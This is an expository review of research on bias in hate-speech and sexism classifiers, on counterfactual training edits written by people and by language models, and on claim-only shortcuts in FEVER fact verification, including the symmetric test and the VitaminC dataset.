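In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) present a method for teams that can't retrain their classifier. They combine the outputs of existing classifiers and reweight the data used to train the combination. They report fairer results across groups with little effect on performance.

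Commercial moderation systems still raise these false alarms. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five moderation services and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. The services flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, yet missed implicit hate.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found something similar in guardrails, the models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of the web sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. At least one of four older filters had already flagged each of these sentences, so the rates for ordinary text would be lower. Two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged sentences they were shown, but the sample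 favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed.

General language models can make the opposite error about women. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four current models on 421 HateCheck templates, each filled with the same seven groups. One model, GLM, had seemed especially prone to false alarms about Black people, with a rate of 10.4% compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But eight of these 13 false alarms were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On identical sentences, GLM's rate for Black people was 3.6 points above the average for the other groups.

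The gap in missed hate speech was more persistent. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. Hy4's output described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced Hy4's gap from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change within the margin of error.

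## Edits by language models compared with edits by people

Edits by people are expensive, but language models can now write edits for very little money. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen and colleagues tested whether the cheaper edits train a classifier as well as people's edits do. They paid $162 for about 40,000 edits from ChatGPT and more than 100,000 ChatGPT labels for test texts. The same number of edits by people would have cost about $8,100 at the 20 cents per edit that Samory and colleagues had paid.

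### Three generators and their instructions

The models rewrote 1,244 sexist texts from Samory and colleagues and about 12,000 hateful and harmless entries from Vidgen and colleagues, all of which people had already edited.

Polyjuice, the oldest of the three generators, is a version of GPT-2 trained to rewrite sentences. The user picks one of eight codes, such as "negation" or "lexical", and gets a rewrite of that type. Nothing in the process refers to sexism or hate, so the rewrite may or may not change the label. Polyjuice produced no usable output for 553 of the sexist texts.

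Sen and colleagues used two models that follow written instructions, the openly available Flan-T5 (the version with 0.8 billion parameters) and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo). Their prompt was similar to the crowdworkers' instructions. In it, they asked for as few changes as possible and a sentence that someone might really say, and they showed one edit that changed too much next to a better one.

The prompt printed for sexism instructs the model to remove "hatespeech" and doesn't mention sexism. This may be a copying error in the appendix. If not, it would help explain why polite stereotypes survived the editing, since "Women are more gentle than men" is sexist under the codebook but hardly hate speech. The printed hate speech prompt also covers only the removal of hate, although nearly half of the hate speech edits involved adding it.

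Sen and colleagues kept any model output that differed from the original by at least one character and did not contain the phrase "As a language model", which often marks a refusal. They assumed that all the remaining edits had the opposite label and trained on them unchecked. They did this deliberately, because checking labels by hand uses up some of the labour that automation should save. But the comparison favours the human edits, which had already been checked to remove failures.

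### Equal training sets and more outside tests

This test again replaced some originals with edits, so every training set for a task was the same size. One classifier was trained on originals alone, four on originals plus edits from a single source (people, Polyjuice, Flan-T5 or ChatGPT), and a sixth on originals plus a random mixture of all four kinds of edit. In the sets that included edits, they made up half the examples for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. All the sexism edits turned sexist texts into harmless ones.

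The 2021 experiment by Sen and colleagues used one outside dataset per task. The new experiment used three for sexism and four for hate speech, along with HateCheck. The largest and newest sexism dataset, from *SemEval-2023 Task 10* by Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), contains 20,000 posts from Reddit and Gab, a social network that explicitly protects far-right speech. Guest and colleagues supplied the third sexism dataset. Qian and colleagues supplied two of the hate speech datasets, and Mandl and colleagues supplied another.

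| Outside dataset | Task | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIST | Sexism | 1,636 | 1,800 | 48% |
| Guest | Sexism | 699 | 5,856 | 11% |
| SemEval-2023 | Sexism | 4,854 | 15,146 | 24% |
| HatEval | Hate speech | 1,260 | 1,740 | 42% |
| Qian, Reddit | Hate speech | 14,614 | 19,162 | 43% |
| Qian, Gab | Hate speech | 5,256 | 17,067 | 24% |
| Mandl | Hate speech | 1,267 | 5,738 | 18% |

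EXIST and HatEval are both nearly balanced, and on balanced data a classifier can raise its macro F1 just by flagging more texts. On EXIST, the edits raised BERT's macro F1 from 0.57 to 0.65. If its error rates on EXIST tweets with a gender word also held for a dataset in which 11% of texts are sexist, the edits would instead lower its macro F1 from 0.57 to 0.52. The new datasets include less balanced ones, where it is harder to get a gain just by flagging more texts.

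### Who wrote the best edits

For both tasks, training on human edits lowered RoBERTa's in-domain scores and raised its scores on almost all the outside datasets. This is the best evidence so far that the 2021 gains were not specific to EXIST and HatEval.

In abuse detection, edits improved RoBERTa as well as BERT, whereas in sentence inference they had not improved RoBERTa when the training sets were the same size.

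Averaged over the outside tests, human edits gave the best results for hate speech, and the mixture of human and machine edits gave the best results for sexism. ChatGPT's edits were close behind in both cases, while edits by Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly. Human edits were also best for hate speech, and the mixture was among the best for sexism, when the classifier was a fine-tuned Flan-T5 or a simpler linear model. The Flan-T5 classifier benefited more from the Polyjuice and Flan-T5 edits than RoBERTa did.

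"Close behind" may be generous for hate speech. Sen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at texts that exactly one of two classifiers gets right. If the first classifier alone is right about *b* texts and the second alone about *c*, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and it can never be larger than the difference between *b* and *c*. For human against ChatGPT edits, the statistic ranged from 3,278 to 17,745 over five runs, on about 70,000 outside texts. The two classifiers' accuracies must therefore have differed by more than 4 percentage points in every run and by at least 25 in one. The statistic doesn't show which classifier was more accurate, and accuracy can move differently from macro F1 when most texts are harmless. Still, differences this large are hard to reconcile with a near tie.

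### Edits that left the label as it was

Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each generator for each task without looking at the originals. They found that 57% of the 300 sexism edits and 70% of the 300 hate speech edits had failed to change the label. ChatGPT failed less often, in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits, so the other two generators together failed about 79% of the time for sexism and 84% for hate speech.

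Edits made up half of each hate speech training set, so at those rates roughly 42% of all its texts had the wrong label if the edits came from Polyjuice or Flan-T5, and 21% if they came from ChatGPT. Random labels would be wrong 50% of the time. For sexism, with half as many edits, only about 3.5% of the texts had the wrong label because of ChatGPT's failures. This is consistent with ChatGPT's edits falling further behind human ones on hate speech than on sexism.

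A failed edit probably does more harm than an ordinary labelling mistake. It is nearly identical to the original but has the opposite label, so every word they share becomes less useful for predicting the label. Here this can happen to all the core features, whereas in sentence inference it happened to only some of them.

Sen and colleagues suspected that Polyjuice and Flan-T5 changed too little. To measure this, they counted the words one must add, delete or replace to turn the original into the edit. They also used a language model to score how similar the two texts are in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

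| Editor | Words changed, sexism | Words changed, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Changing too few words seems to explain why language models' edits fall short of people's for hate speech. It can't fully explain the gap for sexism, because Flan-T5 changed slightly more words than people did, but changed the wrong ones. In "Men are more willing to take risks than women", Flan-T5 replaced "more" with "less", so the sentence was still a stereotype about the sexes. Polyjuice changed "women should not cut men's hair" to say that men shouldn't cut men's hair either.

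ChatGPT tended to rewrite the whole sentence. For example, it changed "Women have more intuition than men" to "People have different levels of intuition regardless of gender." Because nearly all the rest of the sentence changes along with the label, the pair no longer isolates what made the original sexist.

ChatGPT often refused to make a harmless text hateful, though in many cases it complied with the same prompt. The filter removed only refusals that contained the stock phrase, and 5,679 of the 5,759 harmless entries still had an edit afterwards. Some of these edits were apologies. One stated that promoting hate was against the program's rules and recommended a more tolerant society, and it was labelled as hate speech in the training data.

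### Pointwise V-information

Sen and colleagues could feasibly check 600 edits by hand but not tens of thousands, so they looked for a score that would show which edits a classifier could learn from. They used *pointwise V-information* (PVI), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2022. PVI measures how much a text helps a given kind of model predict the text's label, compared with having no text.

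The calculation needs two models of the same kind. One trains on the texts and their labels. The other trains on the same labels with every text left blank, so all it can learn is how common each label is. For a text *x* with label *y*,

PVI = log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*) − log₂ *p*₀(*y*)

where *p* is the probability that the first model gives to the label and *p*₀ the probability that the second one gives to it. If the two labels are equally common, *p*₀ is 0.5. A text whose label gets a probability of 0.9 then has a PVI of log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. A text whose label gets only 0.1 has log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32. Negative values mean that reading the text led the model away from the label, which often happens because the label is wrong.

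The sentence about men taking fewer risks had a PVI of −1.91. With equally common labels, this means the model gave "non-sexist" a probability of about 13%. Four of the five hate speech edits with the lowest PVI were refusals from ChatGPT.

Polyjuice and Flan-T5 edits had the lowest scores overall. In a regression that accounted for edit distance, similarity and type of edit, their sexism edits scored about 0.29 below human ones. Sexism edits scored higher if they removed a gender word and lower if they added one. Hateful edits that added an identity word also scored higher, and this link between identity words and hate can lead to false alarms.

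PVI is only partly convincing as a way to find bad edits automatically. One of the five sexism edits with the lowest scores is "women sportscasters don't bug me", which Flan-T5 made from a complaint that they do. This looks like a successful edit that was hard for the model to classify, and edited data should supply such hard cases. One of the five hate speech edits with the highest scores calls the coronavirus a filthy disease. The model easily learned its "hate" label, which is wrong under Vidgen and colleagues' definition because the sentence attacks no group. ChatGPT wrote all five of these hate speech edits, and all five contain the word "filthy". A classifier trained on many such edits could learn to detect that word instead of hate speech.

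For hate speech, ChatGPT's edits were easier to learn than human ones. Sen and colleagues suggest that human edits help more because they are moderately difficult. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training on edits chosen for their difficulty, and they say it is unclear whether easy examples help a classifier on outside data.

They also averaged PVI over the outside test sets. For sexism, the average rose from −0.05 with originals alone to 0.10 with the mixture of edits, and for hate speech it rose from −0.19 to 0.17. These averages use probabilities rather than a threshold for flagging, so they partly address the worry that edits only make classifiers flag more. The worry remains because, if a classifier's scores were all too low, raising them all would also improve the average. Applying PVI to data from another source also departs from an assumption of the method.

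### Why a mixture full of failed edits did well

Wrong labels do not easily explain which training set worked best for sexism. The best set was a mixture that Sen and colleagues drew at random from all the available edits, so human edits were a small minority. Given the numbers of edits and the hand-checked failure rates, more than 40% of the edits in the mixture must have had the wrong label, yet it did better than human edits alone.

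One possible reason is that human workers tended to remove gender words, which makes "women" a stronger sign of sexism for the classifier. Polyjuice and Flan-T5 mostly left gender words in place, so their failed edits added many texts that mention women to the non-sexist class. Although the edits had failed, this may have helped the classifier, especially on datasets where sexism is rare. Another possible reason is that the mixture was more varied than any single source, since variety had helped in sentence inference. A comparison with varied edits whose labels someone had checked would separate the two explanations.

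Sen and colleagues recommend that people check machine edits and remove the failed ones before training, but they did not measure how well ChatGPT's edits perform after such a check. For sexism, the check would remove only about one in seven of ChatGPT's edits.

### Using ChatGPT to label the posts directly

A language model that can rewrite a sexist post can also be asked whether the post is sexist. Sen and colleagues gave ChatGPT a definition and a few examples, and had it label every test text. It often did better than the fine-tuned classifiers, most clearly on HateCheck, but its results varied widely between datasets.

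Some of that variation came from the format of ChatGPT's answers. The prompt allowed three replies, and the researchers counted anything that was not clearly "sexist" or "hate" as harmless. ChatGPT did not follow the format in 52% of its answers on the Reddit hate speech data and 34% on the Gab data. Sen and colleagues report that leaving those texts out did not change the results significantly.

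On the SemEval sexism data, ChatGPT did much worse than the fine-tuned classifiers. Sen and colleagues suspected *contamination*, meaning that ChatGPT's training data had included the older test sets, perhaps with their labels, which could have raised its scores on those sets but not on the newer SemEval data.

The dates give this some support. The posts are from 2016 to 2018, so ChatGPT could have trained on them, but Kirk and colleagues released the first labels only in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT appeared. Even if ChatGPT had memorised labels from older datasets, it would have had little chance to memorise these.

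But the SemEval data are also unusual in other ways. A tenth of the posts were chosen because two existing classifiers disagreed strongly about them, which makes the set harder than a typical one. The organisers counted only abuse of women as sexism, while the prompt told ChatGPT that sexism can target men, with "men should not cry" as an example. Of the 15,146 non-sexist posts, 2,098 attack some other group. The fine-tuned classifiers were trained on data with the same broad definition as the prompt and still did better, so the definition can't explain the whole gap. Contamination is still a reasonable suspicion, but one new dataset can't confirm it.

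### Newer editors

The 2023 generators are now several model generations old, and later researchers have reported better results with machine edits. According to the page for the Centre for Digital Policy's *Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* (2024), Qureshi, Younus and Caton found that detectors trained on language-model edits can outperform human-based methods. They argue that small human edits often leave offensive wording in texts relabelled as harmless. But such wording is useful for a classifier that should separate hate from mere rudeness, so the two teams partly disagree about what an edit is for.

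Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Energy-based Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy*, tried to turn harmless comments into hateful ones, which is harder than the reverse. When they prompted Flan-T5 with five examples, their classifier classified only 11% of 300 rewritten comments as abusive. They attribute this to the model's safeguards, although many of the outputs were near-copies of the original comments, not refusals.

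Their method, GENES, lets a classifier steer Flan-T5. The model proposes a rewrite, with its internal state nudged towards wording that the classifier considers hateful. In the settings they used for training data, each proposal then gets a score of

(*p* × *s*)¹⁰

where *p* is the classifier's probability that the text is hateful and *s* measures its similarity to the original. A rewrite with *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5 gets only about half the score of one with *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.8. The method rejects anything below a fixed similarity, accepts other proposals with a probability that depends on the score and on how natural the wording is, and repeats. With GENES, the classifier judged about half of the rewrites abusive.

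Supranes and colleagues then added 800 machine-written hateful texts to 5,000 Reddit comments, 1,000 of them hateful, and trained RoBERTa on the combined data. They tested the model on two balanced sets of tweets. This table's shares of harmless tweets flagged are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Added to the training data | AbuseEval: harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Macro F1 | LatentHate: harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Macro F1 |
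|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 12% | 0.70 | 76% | 39% | 0.68 |
| New texts by GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 30% | 0.74 | 83% | 53% | 0.64 |
| Edits by GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 33% | 0.74 | 83% | 53% | 0.63 |
| Edits by GENES | 72% | 23% | 0.75 | 93% | 70% | 0.58 |

All of the additions made the classifier flag more texts, as human edits had done for sexism, partly because the share of hateful texts in the training data rose from 20% to 31%. The extra flagging helped on AbuseEval but not on LatentHate.

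The second and third rows compare GPT-4o-mini's edits with new texts from a method that uses sample comments as inspiration without editing them. The new texts helped and harmed almost exactly as much as the edits. In this experiment, making a text a close variant of a harmless comment had no measurable benefit on outside data.

Supranes and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests to definitions. AbuseEval contains many general insults, which are mostly what the machine edits added. For example, GENES added an insult to the reader's intelligence to "You could just stay in your state". The result is rude but attacks no group, and LatentHate counts only attacks on groups. As in the earlier failure, the edits changed the tone of a text without making it hate speech. When a classifier trained on LatentHate steered the edits, the LatentHate score recovered to 0.65, still below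 the 0.68 achieved without any additions.

The experiment has no human edits in it, so it doesn't show whether people still write better ones. Other recent work covers neighbouring problems:

- *LLM in the Loop* presents more than 8,000 pairs of hateful and harmless texts made with GPT-4o-mini. Its creators used the pairs to train models that rewrite hate speech, not models that detect it.
- In *Labels or Input?*, human raters judged the automatically made harmless memes to be of high quality.
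- *iFlip* (2026) describes a method in which a language model revises its edit repeatedly after feedback. On news articles it changed the label far more often than earlier methods, with a success rate 157.5% higher. Its tests also cover film reviews and inference, but not abuse.
- *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses Claude Opus to switch or remove every sign of a person's gender in texts about occupations. These edits keep the label and change the spurious feature, so they are the reverse of what Samory and colleagues' workers wrote.

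Repeated feedback would probably help with the most common failure of 2023, edits that leave the label unchanged. It wouldn't help with refusals, and it requires a classifier that already identifies hate correctly, which GENES lacked on LatentHate.

### Whether fine-tuned detectors still need edits

Edits for a small classifier matter less if a current language model can label posts well enough without task-specific training, but the evidence on whether it can is mixed. *LLM-Based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* reports that language models without such training did worse than trained classifiers on persuasive and hateful memes and on toxic comments. Using a language model to enrich the training data worked about as well as human annotation, at a fraction of the cost.

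The scores are closer for plain text. On HatEval, human edits brought BERT within a point of GPT5-mini, a far larger model. However, the two scores come from separate studies, and GPT5-mini is no longer among the strongest models.

The main reason to keep training small detectors is size, since a platform has to run its detector on every post. The RoBERTa classifier in the 2023 study has 125 million parameters, while Sen and colleagues list ChatGPT at 175 billion. A large model may therefore be more useful for writing and checking the training data than for classifying posts. Given the 2023 failure rates, a team can't skip the checking.

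## Fact checkers that ignore the evidence, and the symmetric test

An abuse detector classifies a single text, so every edit changes the text it classifies. A fact checker takes a claim and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information to decide. Changing the evidence can therefore change the verdict on the same claim. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to ever win Wimbledon. Her Wikipedia page supported the claim until she won in July 2019, and the updated page refuted it.

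Schuster and colleagues found that classifiers trained on FEVER, the standard fact-checking dataset, often reached a verdict without using the evidence. To measure this, they edited the evidence and left the claim unchanged.

### How FEVER's false claims got their wording

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) describe in *FEVER* how 50 trained annotators produced its 185,445 claims. An annotator got a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote short claims based on it. The annotator then altered each claim in up to six ways. For "Barack Obama toured the UK", the guidelines give these examples:

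| Alteration | Altered claim |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

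In a separate step, annotators who knew each claim's source page but not its source sentence searched Wikipedia for evidence and chose a verdict. Many altered claims turned out to be true, but negating a true claim normally makes it false, so negative wording became a sign that a claim was refuted.

Thorne and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not". The researchers gave them more examples and made the software highlight altered claims that contained "not". This may simply have steered some annotators to other stock phrases, such as "failed to" and "refused to".

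### Verdicts from the claim alone

Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on FEVER's claims without any evidence. It classified 61.7% of the held-out claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, the leading system in the contest built around FEVER, used the evidence and classified 69.7% correctly.

A stronger model makes better use of the evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) reports that RoBERTa scored 61.5% with claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. When the claims with too little information were left out, so that guessing would give about 50%, the scores were 79.1% and 92.2%. The claim alone therefore gave RoBERTa most of what it needed to tell supported claims from refuted ones.

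BERT might have memorized the facts, since its training text included Wikipedia. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained an older network on the claims. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones. FEVER keeps all claims from any one page in the same part of the dataset, so the network with random representations had little chance to learn facts about the subjects of the test claims, and wording must account for most of its success.

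To find the telltale phrases, Schuster and colleagues ranked two-word phrases by *local mutual information*. For a phrase *w* and a verdict *l*,

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) · log( *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) )

*p*(*w*, *l*) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset in which phrase *w* appears in a claim with verdict *l*. The fraction compares how often the verdict occurs with the phrase to how often the verdict occurs overall. Suppose a dataset has a million phrase occurrences, a fifth of them in refuted claims. A phrase that occurs 1,000 times, 830 of them in refuted claims, scores about 1,181 millionths. A phrase that occurs only twice, both times in refuted claims, is a more reliable sign of that verdict but scores only about 3 millionths. The first phrase matters more because a classifier can use it far more often.

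These are some of the phrases that ranked highest for refutation. The last column shows the effect of the reweighting described below.

| Phrase | Share refuted, training claims | Share refuted, held-out claims | Share refuted, training claims after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% | 35% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% | 33% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% | 35% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% | 33% |
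| only ever | 86% | 82% | 31% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% | 32% |

Only about 20% of the training claims are refuted, compared with a third of the held-out ones, which helps explain why most of the held-out shares are higher. Supported claims have telltale phrases too: training claims containing "at least one" were labeled "supported" 90% of the time, according to conference slides by Schuster and colleagues.

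### Two claims, two pieces of evidence, four pairs

The *symmetric test* makes every such phrase useless. It starts from one FEVER pair of a claim and its evidence. In an invented example, the claim is "Lena Marsh did not finish medical school", and the evidence "Marsh graduated from medical school in 1988" refutes it.

An annotator first edits the evidence so that it supports the claim: "Marsh left medical school in 1988 without graduating." The annotator then writes a second claim, which the original evidence supports and the edited evidence refutes: "Lena Marsh finished medical school." Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four test pairs:

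| | "Marsh graduated from medical school in 1988" | "Marsh left medical school in 1988 without graduating" |
|---|---|---|
| "Lena Marsh did not finish medical school" | refuted | supported |
| "Lena Marsh finished medical school" | supported | refuted |

Each claim occurs twice in the test, once with the verdict "supported" and once with "refuted", and so does each piece of evidence. A classifier that sees only the claim has to give the same answer both times. Whether it answers "supported" or "refuted", it is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy over the whole test is exactly 50%. It scores lower if it ever answers "not enough information", which is wrong both times. The same holds for a classifier that sees only the evidence.

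Schuster and colleagues built 956 pairs this way from 239 originals (99 supported and 140 refuted), all of which NSMN had judged correctly. Two people labelled 285 of the 956 pairs and agreed with the intended verdicts 94% of the time, so wrong labels can't explain a large drop in scores.

### How far the classifiers fell

All three classifiers had trained on FEVER. ESIM is an older network for comparing two sentences, and NSMN is a variant of it. The accuracies (in %) are for supported and refuted pairs only:

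| Classifier | FEVER | Symmetric test | FEVER, reweighted | Symmetric test, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 | – | – |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 59.3 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | 84.6 | 61.6 |

Scores just under 60% shouldn't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin flip, because the published scores leave out the original pairs and the test is exactly balanced only when all four pairs are included. If the scores cover the other three pairs, as the numbering in the Schuster and colleagues data release suggests, a classifier that used only the claim and got every original right would get only one of the three right. NSMN got every original right by design, so its 58.7% should then be compared with 33%. It evidently used the evidence some of the time, but far from always.

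The edits often contradict the facts, which could also explain some of the drop. One edited sentence makes the English actor Tim Roth American, which may confuse a model that has learned otherwise. But ESIM, which had no pretraining beyond its word representations, fell 25 points while BERT fell 28, so remembered facts are probably not the main cause.

Stronger models do better even without special training. *Get Your Vitamin C!* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021), which uses the same construction to make training data, reports that two sizes of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, scored 81% and 87% on symmetric pairs after training on FEVER alone. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, though, because the test has two versions. Even for BERT trained only on FEVER, published scores range from 56% to 75%.

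### Reweighting the training claims

Schuster and colleagues thought a symmetric training set would cost too much, so they changed how much each existing claim counts in training. For example, if "did not" occurs in 80 refuted claims, 10 supported ones and 10 without enough information, the claims in the two smaller groups can each count eight times. Every verdict then has a total of 80, so the phrase no longer favours any of them.

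A claim contains many phrases, so one weight has to serve them all. Training example *i* gets an extra weight *α*ᵢ, which can't be negative. For a phrase *j* and a verdict *c*, the remaining bias *b* is the weighted share of claims with the phrase that have that verdict:

*b*(*j*, *c*) = [sum of (1 + *α*ᵢ) over claims with phrase *j* and verdict *c*] / [sum of (1 + *α*ᵢ) over all claims with phrase *j*]

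Before training starts, the method chooses the weights that minimise

Σⱼ max over *c* of *b*(*j*, *c*) + λ‖*α*‖

The first term is smallest when each phrase is spread evenly over the three verdicts, and the second keeps the weights from growing too large. Training then multiplies each example's error by 1 + *α*ᵢ.

After reweighting, the refuted share of claims containing these phrases was close to one third, as the table of phrases shows, but accuracy on the symmetric test rose by only 3.3 points for BERT and 3.4 for ESIM. BERT regained about an eighth of the accuracy it had lost. Perhaps the classifier could still combine several weak cues. Reweighting also adds no examples where changing the evidence changes the verdict, so it discourages one shortcut without training the classifier to use the evidence.

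BERT's FEVER score dropped less than the original paper suggests. In the data release, which repeats the experiment over five runs, BERT's symmetric score rose from 57.5% to 61.6%, while its FEVER score stayed at about 86%. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, also averaged five runs and found that the symmetric score rose from 57.9% to 61.7%, while the FEVER score fell by 0.3 points.

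Another training method seemed to recover much more. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) trained BERT together with a claim-only model, multiplying the two models' probabilities, and removed the claim-only model after training. BERT then gains little from learning cues that the claim-only model already covers. Its symmetric score rose from 56.5% to 66.3%, with no loss on FEVER. However, Utama and colleagues reached only 61.7% with their own version of the method, and the FEVER score fell by 2.5 points.

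### Training on 700 symmetric pairs

Thorne and Vlachos tested edited pairs as training data. A later release of the symmetric data has separate sets of 708 and 712 pairs, so they could train on the first and test on the second. They either mixed the pairs into FEVER or trained on FEVER first and on the pairs afterwards. They also tried *elastic weight consolidation*, which penalises changes to the model's parameters during the second stage, most heavily for the parameters that matter most for FEVER. The accuracies (in %) were:

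| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| Pairs mixed into FEVER | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| FEVER, then the pairs | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| The same with the penalty | 82.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |

Mixing the pairs into the training data enlarged it by less than 1%, yet RoBERTa gained almost nine points on the symmetric test and its FEVER score did not drop. Saving the pairs for the end of training gave larger gains but lowered the FEVER score by 6 to 8 points. Thorne and Vlachos attribute this drop to the lack of a third verdict in the symmetric pairs, which include only supported and refuted claims.

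As with the film reviews, the training and test pairs come from the same editing project. That matters less here, because edited evidence supports one claim and refutes the other, so a classifier can't predict the verdict just by recognising that a sentence was edited.

### What a second text makes possible

In abuse detection, the words that editors changed remained associated with the label, as "women" did with sexism. An editor working with a single text can't avoid this, because the label can't change unless the tweet's text does.

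Fact-checking uses two texts, a claim and its evidence, so an editor can change the evidence and leave the claim as it was. Each claim then appears twice and is supported once, which gives it a 50% chance of being supported whatever it contains. No phrase or combination of phrases in the claim can predict the verdict, so editors don't need a list of spurious features and even cues nobody has noticed are covered. Memorized facts don't help either. A model that has memorized where Tim Roth was born but ignores the evidence gives a claim about his birthplace the same verdict both times, and one of those verdicts is wrong.

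The balance also doesn't take away anything the classifier should keep. Joshi and He had shown that edits also devalue core features that editors leave unchanged. But a fact checker shouldn't be able to reach a verdict from the claim alone, and the claim's words remain useful when combined with the evidence, as the task intends. Joshi and He's objection still applies to the evidence, since a classifier could learn to detect only the kinds of change that editors usually make.

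Sentence inference also involves two texts, but Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit both. Each original hypothesis appeared with all three labels, while each rewritten hypothesis appeared with only one. This may be why the augmented data weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut without removing it.

### Shortcuts that survive the balancing

Symmetry removes cues within the claim or the evidence alone, but not cues in how the two match. For example, one original claim and its evidence both call Tim Roth an English actor, and the edited versions both say "American". A classifier that answers "supported" when the nationalities match and "refuted" when they don't gets all four claim-evidence pairs right. Comparing nationalities is a reasonable way to check this claim, but simple word matching would fail on evidence that expresses the same fact differently. For their later dataset, Schuster,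 Fisch and Barzilay told annotators to avoid copying exact phrases from the evidence where possible.

The symmetric test also leaves out the third verdict, "not enough information", which a classifier can learn to predict from the evidence alone. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a classifier on scientific claims, using a fixed placeholder as the evidence whenever there was not enough information. The classifier recognised the placeholder perfectly. But on 54 human-checked cases with relevant but insufficient evidence, it never chose "not enough information", and mostly answered "supported" or "refuted" with high confidence.

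For large language models, memory is a more serious problem than telltale phrases. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, had models give a verdict and cite the sentences behind it, then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for several rounds. A model can be right to keep its verdict after one deletion, because another sentence may also settle the claim. But the models often kept their verdicts round after round, citing irrelevant sentences or none.

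Deng and colleagues' remedy also changes the evidence but not the claim. They train a model on each claim twice, once with the full evidence and once without the decisive sentences, where the right answer is "not enough information". On four datasets, models trained this way relied more on the evidence than ordinarily fine-tuned models did. However, these pairs balance the labels less than symmetric pairs do, because a true claim appears as "supported" and "not enough information" but never as "refuted". Its wording can therefore still help a model choose between "supported" and "refuted".

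## Contrastive evidence from Wikipedia revisions

The 2019 team turned to reweighting because a symmetric training set seemed too expensive. Two years later, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay found a large existing supply of edited evidence in Wikipedia's revisions. Volunteers update and correct facts there every day, and each of these revisions leaves two nearly identical sentences that disagree about something. Two such texts are *contrastive evidence* when one supports a claim and the other does not. The resulting dataset, VitaminC, has 488,904 claim-evidence pairs, compared with 956 in the symmetric test.

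### From 200 million revisions to two opposed claims

The researchers started with the 5,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles of January 2020, the articles those refer to, and every article used in FEVER. They collected up to 500 recent revisions of each, and in May 2020 they added all the articles on COVID-19. This gave them about 200 million revisions, many of which only fix grammar, reword a sentence or add links.

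A BERT classifier picked out the edited sentences most likely to contain a change of fact, and annotators checked 304,671 of them. They judged that 107,056 (35%) did contain one. They rejected one edit that changed "stringent" actions against the virus to "drastic" ones, and another that only swapped the order of deaths and recoveries.

A group of 70 native English speakers then wrote two opposed claims for each factual revision where possible. The old sentence supports the first claim and the new sentence refutes it, while the second claim works the other way round. In one revision, an editor had updated the sales of Toyota's Prius cars:

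| Claim | Old sentence: 4.7 million sold, 66.8% of Toyota's hybrid sales | New sentence: 5.264 million sold, 65.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Prius sold less than 5 million units, over 65.5% of sales | supported | refuted |
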